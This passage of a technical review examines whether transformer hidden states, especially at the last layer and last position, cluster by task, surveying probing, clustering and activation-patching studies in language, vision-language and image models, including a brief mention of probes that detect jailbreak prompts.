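| Prompt length | Prompts for one task are ten times as long | Match the lengths |

*Probing Intrinsic Medical Task Relationships* (Muth, Marinov and Reiß, 2026) clearly shows the influence of the dataset. The study combines 30 tasks, such as outlining an organ, removing noise or rotating the image, with 39 datasets of X-rays, ultrasound scans, microscope images and other medical images. Nearly every task occurs with nearly every dataset, so the researchers could colour the same plot by task or by dataset. One of their models was CLIP, whose image encoder learned from matching images to captions. They ran the encoder on each example's input and output images and joined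 the two vectors.

In the t-SNE plot, the CLIP vectors formed some task clusters but grouped mainly by dataset. If the points had been coloured only by task, a reader might have seen the scattered patches as a weak grouping by task and missed the stronger grouping by dataset.

Muth and colleagues also predicted each example's task and dataset from its nearest neighbours in the full space. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.6% for tasks and 81.8% for datasets. The scores may still be consistent with the plot. If examples cluster by dataset, and by task within each dataset, an example's nearest neighbours share both its dataset and its task. The high task score would then not mean that X-ray denoising lies near ultrasound denoising. Excluding neighbours from the same dataset would test whether it does.

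The researchers also trained a network of their own to group examples by task. In one version, they added mismatched pairs, which combined the input image from one example with the output image from another example of the same task and dataset. With these pairs in training, the task score rose slightly, from 89.2% to 90.2%, and the dataset score fell from 84.1% to 78.7%. Todd's prompts with shuffled answers are a comparable control for language models.

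The study is a warning about datasets rather than evidence about final hidden states, because CLIP's image encoder is not a transformer decoder and performed none of the 30 tasks.

### A crossed design

A researcher can remove most of these confounds by combining every task with every format and every template. With the same 40 countries, the free-answer prompts for the capital and currency tasks would be "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" and "France → euro, Japan → yen, Italy →". In the A/B format, each line offers both answers, for example "Italy: (A) Rome (B) euro →". The capital and currency prompts then contain the same countries and options, and differ only in the letters given as answers to the examples.

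Each country should appear once with its capital as option A and once with its capital as option B, so that A is correct equally often in both tasks. With five templates, this makes 400 free-answer prompts and 800 A/B prompts.

The free answers alone can't show whether the states group by task or by answer, because the output space changes with the task. The A/B format can separate the two if one looks for each state's nearest neighbour only among prompts with a different country, a different template and the opposite order of options. Because the order is reversed, each of these prompts shares either the state's task or its answer letter, but not both.

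| States group by | Free answers | A/B answers | Nearest neighbour has the same task (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Capitals apart from currencies | Capitals apart from currencies | Near 100% |
| Answer | Cities apart from currencies, or one group per answer | A apart from B, with both tasks in each group | Near 0% |
| Format only | No separation by task | No separation by task | About 50% |

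Without the condition on the order of options, this test could give a false positive. States might form four groups, one for each combination of answer letter and option order. Because the letter and order together determine the task, each group would contain a single task, and ordinary nearest-neighbour accuracy would be perfect. A linear probe is less vulnerable because neither the letter nor the order alone predicts the task.

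Another test is to pool the two formats. If states group by task, free-answer and A/B prompts about capitals should lie together. If they group by format or by answer, the two formats should separate, since no A/B answer is a city or a currency. But even if the formats separate, the states could still encode the task in a direction with less variance, as in the example with four countries. To check for that, one could train a probe for task on free-answer prompts and test it on A/B prompts. Its accuracy should stay near 50% if the states encode only the answer and the format.

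Even if the probe transfers to the A/B format, the final hidden state would need a closer look, because the probe may have learned to detect raised scores for city names. The format removes the difference between the tasks' top answers, but their runners-up may still differ. On capital questions, for example, "Rome" may remain a likely alternative to "A".

The balanced design also makes it possible to split the states into separate effects, as in the statistical method called analysis of variance:

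state = overall average + task effect + format effect + interaction + remainder

If the task effect is large, the same shift separates capitals from currencies in both formats, whereas a large interaction means that the direction of separation depends on the format. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports that class averages, linear discriminant analysis and linear probes recover the same task vectors when the effects of the task and the current token add up. Disagreement between these methods is a reason to look for an interaction.

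The model will get some questions wrong. Removing only those questions would leave the conditions unbalanced, for example if most of the errors were on A/B questions about currencies. It is safer to remove a country from every condition if the model fails on it in any of them, and to also report the results with all countries included.

The closest published experiment is in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). They combined seven relations, including antonyms, translation and plurals, with three formats: free answers in English, free answers in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. They calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts and correlated it with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 where they don't. They did the same with a second table for question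 type, free or multiple choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate tables for the relation, the language, the type of response and other attributes, so each possible confound gets its own score.

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors group by format more than by relation, but these vectors are sums of attention-head outputs, not final hidden states. Some of the grouping by relation could also come from vocabulary, since the past-tense prompts contain verbs and the plural prompts contain nouns. Comparing the two tasks that use the same countries would rule out this explanation.

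## Do the final hidden states of language models cluster by task?

In several language models, the final hidden states cluster by task, at least when the tasks call for different kinds of answer. The evidence is limited, because few studies measure the last layer at the last position, and those that do mostly compare tasks whose prompts also differ in vocabulary and format. When tasks share a small set of answers, states in the late layers tend to group by answer instead.

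### Clusters in the last layer

In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2025) trained a six-layer model from scratch on 50 artificial tasks. Each task consists of five pairs of symbols, such as A → K, and all tasks draw on the same 25 symbols. A prompt is an instruction, written as a string of other symbols, followed by the input symbol in the last position. Many tasks use the same inputs, so the model has to work out the task from the instruction. To vary the wording, Wu and Varshney generated each task's instructions from up to six random grammars.

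In a 2024 preprint, Wu and Varshney ran k-means on the last-position states of each layer, with the number of clusters set to the true number of tasks. The clusters matched the tasks better as training progressed, and generally better in higher layers. The F1 score exceeded 0.9 late in training. Within a single task, the states split further by the grammar of the instruction and by the particular input–output pair.

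The clusters formed gradually, but the model's accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs, even as the training loss fell, and then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model learns to identify tasks before it learns to solve them. They also report a correlation between clustering and accuracy during training, which generally increased with depth, to more than 0.6. This is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

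Similar instructions alone can't explain the clusters. For some prompts, the researchers changed one symbol of the instruction and assigned the altered instruction to a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. The altered prompts mostly ended up in different clusters from the originals. However, their answers also differed, so the prompts would have separated even if the states encoded only the upcoming answer.

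Two choices in the analysis make the clusters hard to interpret. The researchers ran t-SNE before k-means whenever this improved the score, which may have exaggerated the separation. They avoided this problem in a second test by finding the ten training prompts nearest to each new prompt in the original space. The share of these neighbours with the same task as the new prompt rose sharply during training. But each input–output pair belongs to only one task, and the training set contains about 29 prompts for each pair. All ten neighbours could therefore have the same input and answer as the new prompt, which would guarantee that they share its task.

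This model's final state has 768 entries for a vocabulary of about 60 symbols, so, like the small Markov model described earlier, it has room for information that does not affect the prediction. Wu and Varshney found similar clusters in a version with only 32 entries, where the prediction could in principle determine the whole normalised state, including which cluster it falls in.

For pretrained models, they used 16 of Hendel's word tasks and asked ChatGPT for 50 versions of each instruction. They grouped the tasks into translation, linguistic tasks such as plurals, and factual knowledge. The table shows how well the k-means clusters matched three sets of labels, measured by the adjusted Rand index.

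| Model | 3 categories | 16 tasks | Task and word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Instruct GPT-J 6B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The paper labels the first column "task", but a task is usually defined as a mapping, which corresponds to the second column, where the scores are much lower. The scores in the third column may be high because prompts with the same word pair end in the same query word, so their states start from the same vector at the last position. All the figures come from whichever layer best matched the three categories, so they don't show what happens in the last layer.

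### Llama 2 before and after instruction tuning

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) examined the last layer of a pretrained model in *Layer by Layer*, which has the same main title as the paper by Skean and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 datasets in 12 groups, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They made t-SNE plots of the last-position states in each of the 32 layers before and after fine-tuning.

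In layer 1, the two models gave similar plots. In layers 10 to 15, the tuned model formed more distinct groups than the original, and the groups became clearer in later layers, up to layer 32. This is direct evidence about final hidden states from a model with a realistic range of tasks, but the grouping was judged by eye from plots. The groups also differ in much more than the task, since a summarisation prompt contains a long text and each dataset has its own ten instruction templates.

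The paper's main quantitative measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), does not measure clustering. It compares two models on the same n prompts. Let Y hold the states from one model, with one row per prompt, and Z the states from the other. With the average state subtracted from each, the n × n tables K = Y·Yᵀ and M = Z·Zᵀ contain the dot product of every pair of prompts, and

CKA = ⟨K, M⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨M, M⟩)

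where ⟨K, M⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The value is 1 when both models arrange the prompts in the same way, up to scale.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen calculated the similarity for one task at a time, comparing each of the two Llama models with a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on that task alone. The original model's similarity to these copies generally fell with depth, while the tuned model's was high for all tasks in layers 10 to 15 and stayed fairly high up to the last layer. They conclude that the tuned model holds task-specific information from the middle layers onward.

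That may be right, but CKA does not measure where the tasks lie relative to each other. It subtracts each task's average state, so moving the states of all 60 tasks on top of one another would not change any CKA value. The paper's other figure, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, is also an average over separate tasks. Its rise after tuning describes the spread within tasks, not the distances between them.

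### GPT-2 and averaged states

In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) wrote synthetic prompts of three types (sentiment, addition and factual questions) and trained a linear probe to tell the types apart in three versions of GPT-2. Average accuracy at the last layer was 67% for DistilGPT2, 60% for GPT-2 and 73% for GPT-2 Medium. Guessing would give 33% if the types were equally common.

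When they repeated this at every layer, accuracy in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium rose towards the later layers. In GPT-2 Medium it approached 90% in the final layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 73% that the same paper reports for the last layer. Accuracy in DistilGPT2 peaked around layers 5 to 6, which the paper describes as the middle of the network, but the model has only six layers. The scores are surprisingly low for such different prompts, because the digits alone should identify the addition prompts.

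Raja and Vats averaged the last layer's states over all tokens of the prompt, rather than using only the state at the last position. Most of those states predict the next word of the prompt. In an addition prompt, for example, many of them would give high scores to digits and symbols. The average can therefore reveal the type of prompt from its vocabulary, even if the state at the last position contains nothing about the task.

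The t-SNE plots of these averages are also inconsistent. The largest model had the clearest clusters with the three types of prompt. With four types, it was the most accurate model, but its clusters were not the clearest.

### Tasks that share their answers

Multiple-choice questions remove the differences in output space, because every answer is a letter. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied 9,181 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects from law to physics, with four options per question. In each layer, they clustered the states at the last position using a method that finds regions where the states are unusually dense. Unlike k-means, this method does not need the number of clusters to be set in advance. They compared the clusters with the subjects and the correct letters.

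| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, 5 examples | Letter, 5 examples | Letter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |

Each subject score is the highest adjusted Rand index in any layer. With five examples, this peak occurs within roughly the first seven layers. The letter scores come from the second half of the network. In Llama 3 70B with examples, five large clusters contained about 80% of the questions between layers 40 and 77. In four of these clusters, over 90% of the questions had the same letter. This roughly matches the earlier two-dimensional example, where multiple-choice questions about capitals and currencies fell on the same points.

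The early subject clusters may reflect text shared between prompts. MMLU provides only five example questions per subject, so all five-example prompts in a subject contain the same examples. Without examples, the clusters matched the subjects far less closely.

In the two smaller models with five examples, the late states barely clustered by letter. In Llama 3 8B, a single cluster held 70% of the questions. Doimo and colleagues explain that states can be on the correct side of a boundary while many of them lie close to it, which leaves no gap between groups. Confident predictions move the states away from the boundary, which would account for the clearer clusters in the larger, more accurate model and after fine-tuning.

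The researchers measured the input to each layer but not the output of the last one, so these results don't cover the final hidden state. A subject is also more a topic than a task, since every question asks for the same thing. And although the later states clustered by letter instead of subject, a probe might still be able to read the subject from them. The persona experiment by Yan and colleagues does include the last layer, where the states for yes-or-no questions split by answer while the persona remained visible.

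*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) also examined the last layer on tasks that share the same possible answers. Lin fine-tuned GPT-2 on a text version of a neuroscience experiment. Each prompt gives the strength of dots' motion to the left and right, and the amounts of green and red. A cue at the start tells the model whether to judge by motion or colour, and the answer is always left or right. The two cues in effect set two tasks with the same inputs and possible answers.

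Lin plotted the last layer's states with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. The states were arranged by token position and showed no visible relation to the cue or the answer. This is weak evidence against task clusters, because the plot includes every position, and differences between positions could easily hide smaller differences between cues. Classifiers could still read several variables from a single entry of the state, and more information relevant to the decision was readable at later positions. Plotting only the last position would have been a better test.

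### Peaks in the middle layers

Han and colleagues chose tasks that share the same inputs and have similar answers. One set consists of the six logical operations described earlier. In the other, the model receives a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal* and must give its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearest-neighbour task accuracy at the last position peaked at layer 15 of 32 for the word classes and at layer 13 for the logical operations. They plot the other layers but give averages only for these two layers.

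With four examples per prompt, the average was 0.68 for word classes and 0.43 for logical operations. Random guessing among seven classes, including the null class, would give 0.14. Nouns and pronouns were easy to identify, as were AND and OR, while adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped with the null class.

The logical operations have a confound that may explain part of this. For random binary inputs, AND and NOR output 1 a quarter of the time, OR and NAND three quarters of the time, and XOR and XNOR half the time, as do the random answers of the null class. If the hidden state encoded only the share of ones in the examples' answers, XOR and XNOR would be confused with the null class, as they were in Llama. The seven classes would fall into three groups, and guessing within each group would be right 3/7 of the time, or 43%, which exactly matches the measured average. The match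 may be a coincidence, since four examples give only a noisy estimate of the share. The clear clusters for AND and OR with ten examples also suggest that the state encoded more than the share of ones.

Tasks with higher scores were usually also the ones on which the model was more accurate. The same was true in Llama 70B and three sizes of Gemma 2, and both quantities rose together over the training of OLMo-7B. Han and colleagues then tried to change them:

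| Llama-3.1-8B | Word classes, score | Accuracy | Logical operations, score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the last ten layers could not have changed the scores, because they were measured at a layer below those ten. The table therefore can't show whether this training made the final states separate better or worse. Stating the task made it almost perfectly readable from the hidden states, but accuracy on word classes rose by only nine points, so clear task clusters in the middle of the network don't guarantee that the model can perform the task. For logical operations, stating the task made it readable even in the earliest layers, which suggests that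 the score partly reflects the added words.

The separation also peaks in the middle layers when a model writes out its own reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B solve problems in mathematics and other theorem-based subjects. GPT-5 split the solutions into steps and labelled each as one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or breaking a problem into parts. Its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample. Jeong and colleagues mainly used the state at the middle token of each step. The model generated the next token from that position, so these states belong to a column that ends in a prediction.

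For each operation, they found a direction that distinguished it from the others and tested it on new steps. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a step with that operation scores higher than a step with another, so 0.5 is chance. Separation was strongest in the middle layers of all three models.

The controls are the most thorough in any of these studies. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on hidden states averaged over each step reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words and 0.718 for one given only the step's position in the solution. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.919 on steps that contained words typical of a different operation. Vocabulary was clearly informative, but the hidden states contained information beyond it.

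Another comparison held the current token fixed. The researchers took common words such as "the", "of" and "so" from different operations, such as recalling a formula or drawing a conclusion, and followed their states through the layers of Qwen3-8B. The states were mixed in the early layers, separated by operation in the middle and late layers, and became more mixed again in the last layer. This fits the final state's role in predicting the next token, because the word after "the" depends more on the problem than on the operation.

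### Why the best layer differs

| Study | Layer | Position | Tasks | Measure | Controls | Clearest separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Varshney, small model | All 6 | Last | 50 symbol tasks, shared answers | k-means, nearest neighbours | New and slightly altered instructions | Higher layers |
| Wu and Varshney, pretrained models | Best only | Last | 16 word tasks in 3 categories | k-means | 50 wordings per task | Not reported |
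| Zhao, Ziser and Cohen | All 32 | Last | 12 groups of datasets | t-SNE plots | Same model before tuning | Late layers, after tuning |
| Raja and Vats | All | Average over prompt | 3 types of synthetic prompt | Linear probe | Ten random splits | Last layers in the larger models |
| Doimo and colleagues | Input to each | Last | 57 subjects, answers A to D | Density clusters | Examples, no examples or fine-tuning | Subjects early, letters late |
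| Lin | Last | All | 2 rules, answers left or right | UMAP, classifiers | Shuffled labels | Not compared |
| Han and colleagues | All 32 | Last | 6 word classes, 6 logical operations | Nearest neighbours | Similar inputs, null class | Layers 15 and 13 |
| Jeong and colleagues | All | Middle of each step, also first, last and average | 8 reasoning operations | Linear directions | Words, position, random labels | Middle layers |

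The disagreement may come partly from pooling, which averages hidden states over several tokens. When Jeong and colleagues left out the supervised projection from their main analysis, averaging over a step instead of taking its middle token raised the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.938 in Qwen3-8B, and by 0.05 to 0.08 in the other two models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) also finds that an average over generated tokens captures meaning better than any single token. So studies that pool will tend to find more structure. But in Jeong's experiments, averaging often strengthened the separation starting in earlier layers, which would not produce a late peak like GPT-2's. This isn't conclusive for GPT-2, because the average there covers a whole prompt rather than one step.

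Fine-tuning has a clearer effect, because the late layers can change to suit the training. Llama 2's late states separated more by task after it was fine-tuned on many tasks with different outputs. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose a letter, and the late states of those models separated more by letter. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also rose towards the top layers in GPT-2 models that weren't fine-tuned.

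The choice of measure probably matters less for the location of the peak. Han and colleagues counted neighbours and Jeong and colleagues used linear directions, but both found the peak in the middle layers. Han and colleagues also report that the tasks became separable in UMAP plots where their score peaked, although UMAP is also based on nearest neighbours. Jeong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the supervised projection, but they report only averages over a range of middle layers, which can't show whether the peak moved.

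Differences in output space would explain most of the pattern. The tasks tested on Llama 2 and GPT-2 call for different kinds of text, and they separated most clearly in the late layers. Logical operations, which all produce binary digits, and reasoning steps, which share much of their vocabulary, separated most clearly in the middle layers. Wu and Varshney's small model is an exception. Its tasks share their answers but still cluster in the higher layers, possibly because its vocabulary is small.

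This explanation is still untested, because none of these studies compared separate and shared answer sets on the same tasks. The studies also differed in their models, prompts and measures, any of which could have contributed to the different results.

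## Do vision-language models behave the same way?

A vision-language model such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL is usually a transformer decoder with an image encoder attached. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, and each vector takes its own position in the decoder's input sequence, alongside the words. The readout at the top of the network is unchanged, so everything that follows from it also applies to vision-language models.

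Images make a new test possible, because a researcher can pose the same task in words and in pictures. If the states still group by task, the vocabulary of the inputs can't be the reason.

### The same task in words and pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, created six tasks that ask for a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, or a food's colour or flavour. The prompt presents each task in one of three forms: five written examples ("Greece", then "Athens"), five pictures with written answers (a flag, then "Athens"), or an instruction ("The capital city of the country:"). They saved the hidden state at the last delimiter, the colon after which the model has to answer.

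The three models tested have seven or eight billion parameters. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 each join a pretrained language model to a pretrained image encoder. Mantis-Fuyu was trained on images and text together from the start, and it uses a single linear layer to turn image patches into vectors.

For Idefics2, Luo and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of states from layer 23 of 32, with 30 points for each combination of task and modality. They applied the model's final normalisation first, so differences in vector length did not affect the plot. The points grouped by task, with written and pictorial prompts mixed in each group, but the two food tasks overlapped. They suggest that this is because a food's colour and flavour are correlated. In the same layer, the states at the example inputs (the words and image patches) showed no grouping by task and depended much more on modality.

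The design removes some of the confounds discussed earlier. The capital and currency tasks use the same countries as inputs, yet their states separated. But each task has its own set of possible answers, and these are written words in both modalities, so "Athens" can appear in prompts with flags and in prompts with country names. The plot therefore can't show whether the states group together because the task is naming capitals or because the answers are cities.

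### Moving a task from text to images

The stronger evidence comes from patching. Luo and colleagues took the state from a prompt with written examples and inserted it at the same layer into a run that contained only a picture and the delimiter. They chose the layer on separate validation data and counted an answer as correct if its first token matched. These are the average accuracies on image queries over the six tasks:

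| Model | Written examples in the prompt | Vector from written examples | Picture examples in the prompt | Vector from picture examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | not supported | not supported |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. In text-only models, patching usually scores somewhat lower than the full prompt, but here one vector scored far higher than the written examples it came from. The vector can't contain more information about the task than those examples do. The models failed to apply written examples to a picture, often describing the picture instead, and patching helps by forcing the task onto the query.

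This failure does not always occur. Idefics2 scored 63% with the full prompt and 69% with the patch on three tasks made from ordinary questions about photographs, with long written descriptions as examples.

Vectors from pictures worked less well than vectors from text, perhaps because the model first has to recognise what each picture shows. The difference was extreme for the task of naming an animal's young. In Idefics2, the picture-based vector for this task worked on 3% of image queries and 4% of text queries, while the text-based vector worked on 62% and 54%. Yet the task formed a distinct group containing both modalities in the t-SNE plot. The patching layer may not have been the plotted one, but the results suggest that two states can be close together in a plot and have very different effects.

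The task vectors seem to come largely from the language model. LLaVA-v1.5 started from the language model Vicuna, and Idefics2 from Mistral. Given the same written examples, the vectors from Vicuna and LLaVA had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and those from Mistral and Idefics2 had 0.89. Mismatched pairs of vectors averaged 0.58, which is a fairer baseline than zero. The language models' vectors also worked on image queries in the vision-language models. Accuracy was 37% for LLaVA and 52% for Idefics2, slightly higher than with the vision-language models' own vectors, so training on images had left the representation of these tasks mostly intact.

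Each task has just one instruction, so instructions can't form clusters of their own, and the evidence for them again comes from patching. In Idefics2, an instruction vector did about as well on image queries as a vector from five written examples, and averaging the two improved on the example vector by 18%. Instruction vectors could also override a question already in the prompt. When the prompt asked one question about a photograph and the patched vector came from another, the model attempted the second question in 36% of cases, compared with 9% when the second question was put in the system prompt.

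### Three phases at the last position

Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the delimiter at every layer of Idefics2. For the capitals task, the early layers gave "auf", which the lens returns for any colon in this model. The middle layers gave words that describe the task, such as "headquarters", and the late layers gave cities such as "Rome".

They then tracked the relative scores of three tokens: "auf" for the input, a task word such as "capital", and the correct answer. The input token scored highest for about the first 50% of the layers, the task word for the next 40% and the answer for the last 10%. The pattern was similar for text and image examples.

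The end of this sequence is partly guaranteed, because the lens at the last layer is the model's own readout. How late the change comes is more informative. The comparison also shows only which of three words scores highest, so the information behind the other two may still be present.

The plot shows layer 23, which is well inside the task phase, so its clusters are not evidence about layer 32. A final-layer plot of the same prompts might look similar, but for a different reason. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, capitals could separate from currencies simply because their predicted answers differ. Within the currency task, many countries share the answer "euro", so their states should cluster tightly whether the prompt used flags or names.

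Tasks with overlapping answers would be more revealing, and Luo and colleagues' material already includes two. One of their questions about photographs asks for the colour of a man's shirt, and the food-colour task also has colour answers. At layer 23, the hidden states for these tasks should form two groups if they represent the task. In the last layer, the states for a green shirt and a green vegetable should be close together, to the extent that the model's second- and third-ranked answers also match.

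The patching results also show signs of this change. For most tasks, accuracy peaked sharply at one depth and then fell, but for food colours and flavours it plateaued in later layers. Luo and colleagues attribute the plateau to the small number of possible answers. A late state carries something close to the donor's answer, and a copied "green" or "sweet" is right for many foods. Always giving the most common answer scores 24% on colours and 31% on flavours, but 0% on capitals.

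A newer model goes through a comparable sequence when researchers measure it by intervention instead of with the lens. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter is inside the star. They copied the state at the final colon from one run into another with a different image and a different question. The result depended on the layer, out of 36:

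- Up to layer 20, the second run kept its own answer in at least 99.6% of cases.
- From layer 23 to layer 29, it gave the letter in its own image at the position where the first run's answer had been.
- From layer 30, it repeated the first run's letter in at least 95% of cases.

The middle states thus encoded a location in the image, which is more specific than a task, and the model still had to read the letter there. If the colon had carried the request to look for the star, the second run would have found the star in its own image, but this happened in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. The model had already matched the shape to a panel at an earlier token, the word "star", and attention heads then brought the location to the colon. This suggests that the middle phase can hold a partly worked-out result instead of a description of the task. The experiment doesn't test for task clusters,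 because all of the prompts pose the same kind of question.

In this model, the last-position state determines the answer over just under a fifth of the layers, compared with a tenth in Idefics2. These estimates come from different methods, so they don't establish a fixed boundary for the answer phase in vision-language models. Under either estimate, the final hidden state is in the answer phase.

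### Image-only models and Gato

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for task vectors in MAE-VQGAN, an image model without language. The model completes a two-by-two grid of images. The top row shows an example input and its output, the bottom left shows a new input, and the model draws the missing output. Depending on the example, it might separate an object from its background, brighten a dark photograph, fill in a hole or add colour.

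This model is an encoder–decoder that does not process image patches in order, so it has no last position and no counterpart of F. Hojel and colleagues examined the outputs of its attention heads, 16 in each of 32 layers. They ranked the heads by the ratio of the variance between tasks to the variance within tasks, then tested whether the outputs clustered:

| Head | Variance ratio | Silhouette by task |
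|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 3 | 2.17 | 0.36 |
| Layer 11, head 3 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Layer 4, head 3 (random choice) | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Layer 18, head 16 (random choice) | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Layer 2, head 12 (low-ranked) | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 2, head 16 (low-ranked) | 0.02 | −0.05 |

In a t-SNE plot, the outputs of the top-ranked head grouped clearly by task. The outputs of a low-ranked head one layer higher, in layer 27, formed many small groups that each mixed several tasks. Hojel and colleagues think these groups probably reflect image content. Depth alone therefore does not determine how activations group, and summing all the heads in a layer could hide a clear grouping in one of them.

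They also acknowledge that a high ratio can come from properties other than the task. Cut-out masks are black and white while the other outputs are photographs, so a head that responds only to the range of colours would separate the cut-out task from the rest. For a better check, they removed the example from the grid and patched in average head outputs at selected positions. On colouring, the mean squared error fell from 0.62 with an example to 0.45 with the patch, and the other three tasks also improved. The selected positions were spread over many heads in both the encoder and the decoder, so the task was not available in any single vector.

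Gato, a 2022 DeepMind transformer that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm, is an early example of a model with many kinds of input whose hidden states cluster by task. Its developers sampled 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks and took 128 consecutive tokens from each. They averaged the token states within each episode at layer 12, halfway up the network, reduced the averages to 50 dimensions and plotted them with t-SNE. Each task formed a clear cluster, and tasks from the same domain were close together.

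An average over 128 tokens mostly reflects the model's inputs. Atari frames differ from robot readings whether or not the model recognises a task, and much of the image-and-text data overlapped with plain text. The plot also placed a control task that Gato had never trained on next to a similar one, which would be expected if the states grouped by how the observations look. Either the averaging or the choice of layer is enough to rule out the plot as evidence about final hidden states.

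### What studies of the last layer have measured

*The First to Know* (2024) comes closest to a direct test of F in vision-language models. Zhao, Xu and colleagues gave seven models image–question pairs and trained linear classifiers on the logits of the first answer token. Because the logits are a linear function of the normalised final state, these classifiers are in effect linear probes of F.

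The probes had to recognise three kinds of prompt: questions that the image can't answer, attempts to elicit harmful content (jailbreaks), and questions with a false premise, such as asking what three cats are doing when there are two. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder. The table gives accuracy on new examples for the version of LLaVA with seven billion parameters:

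| Probe input | Unanswerable | Jailbreak | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's first logits | 83.3% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| CLIP, image only | 76.2% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| CLIP, text only | 71.9% | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| CLIP, image and text | 80.5% | 87.1% | 82.8% |

The first word of an answer is usually uninformative, like "The", so the probes must have used the scores of other tokens. But most of the signal was already present in CLIP, which doesn't answer questions. On jailbreaks, a probe of the text alone did almost as well as a probe of LLaVA, and Zhao and colleagues found that these prompts often contain telltale phrases and darker images. The best evidence that LLaVA encodes more than CLIP does comes from the false-premise questions, where the probe of LLaVA's final state beat every version of the CLIP probe by more than seven points. These are types of prompt, not tasks in the sense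 of mappings, and a linear probe can succeed even if the states don't form clusters.

In the same study, probes of LLaVA's hidden states worked about as well from around layer 10, and slightly worse in the last few layers. Those states belong to the first generated token, one column to the right of F, so the top one predicts the second token of the answer. The second token's logits were also less informative than the first's. The drop is therefore not evidence that F holds less information than the middle layers below it.

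In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) extracted the final-layer state at the last input token from three Qwen models and InternVL3.5-8B, using prompts that asked which furniture-assembly diagram matches a video. They measured the cosine similarity between this state and the average state of the diagram's tokens, with and without written descriptions of the diagrams. Adding the descriptions lowered the similarity by 59% in Qwen3-VL-8B, 39% in InternVL3.5-8B and 12% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and raised it by 24% in Qwen3.5-VL-9B.

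Liu and colleagues interpret the similarity as the diagram's influence on the prediction. That is doubtful if the diagram states also come from the last layer, as the description suggests, because no attention head reads that layer. Similarity between two states there means only that they lead to similar predictions. The attention measurements are firmer evidence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of the last token's attention on the diagrams fell from 8.1% to 3.9%. All 100 questions in this analysis were of one type, so neither result shows whether tasks form clusters.

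In a third study, *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) came close to making the missing plot. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on six visual tasks, with 16 extra tokens in each prompt that the model could use to process the image. They then made a t-SNE plot of final-layer states from 50 examples of each task, but they included every token position and coloured the points by token type rather than task. Most of the extra tokens fell among the image tokens, and some formed a compact cluster of their own.

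With the same data, one could plot the last position alone, coloured by task. Five of the six tasks are multiple choice, and the sixth asks for a count. If final states mainly reflect the coming answer, the counting task should form its own cluster, while the other five should mix and cluster by answer letter.

### When a hidden state feeds another module

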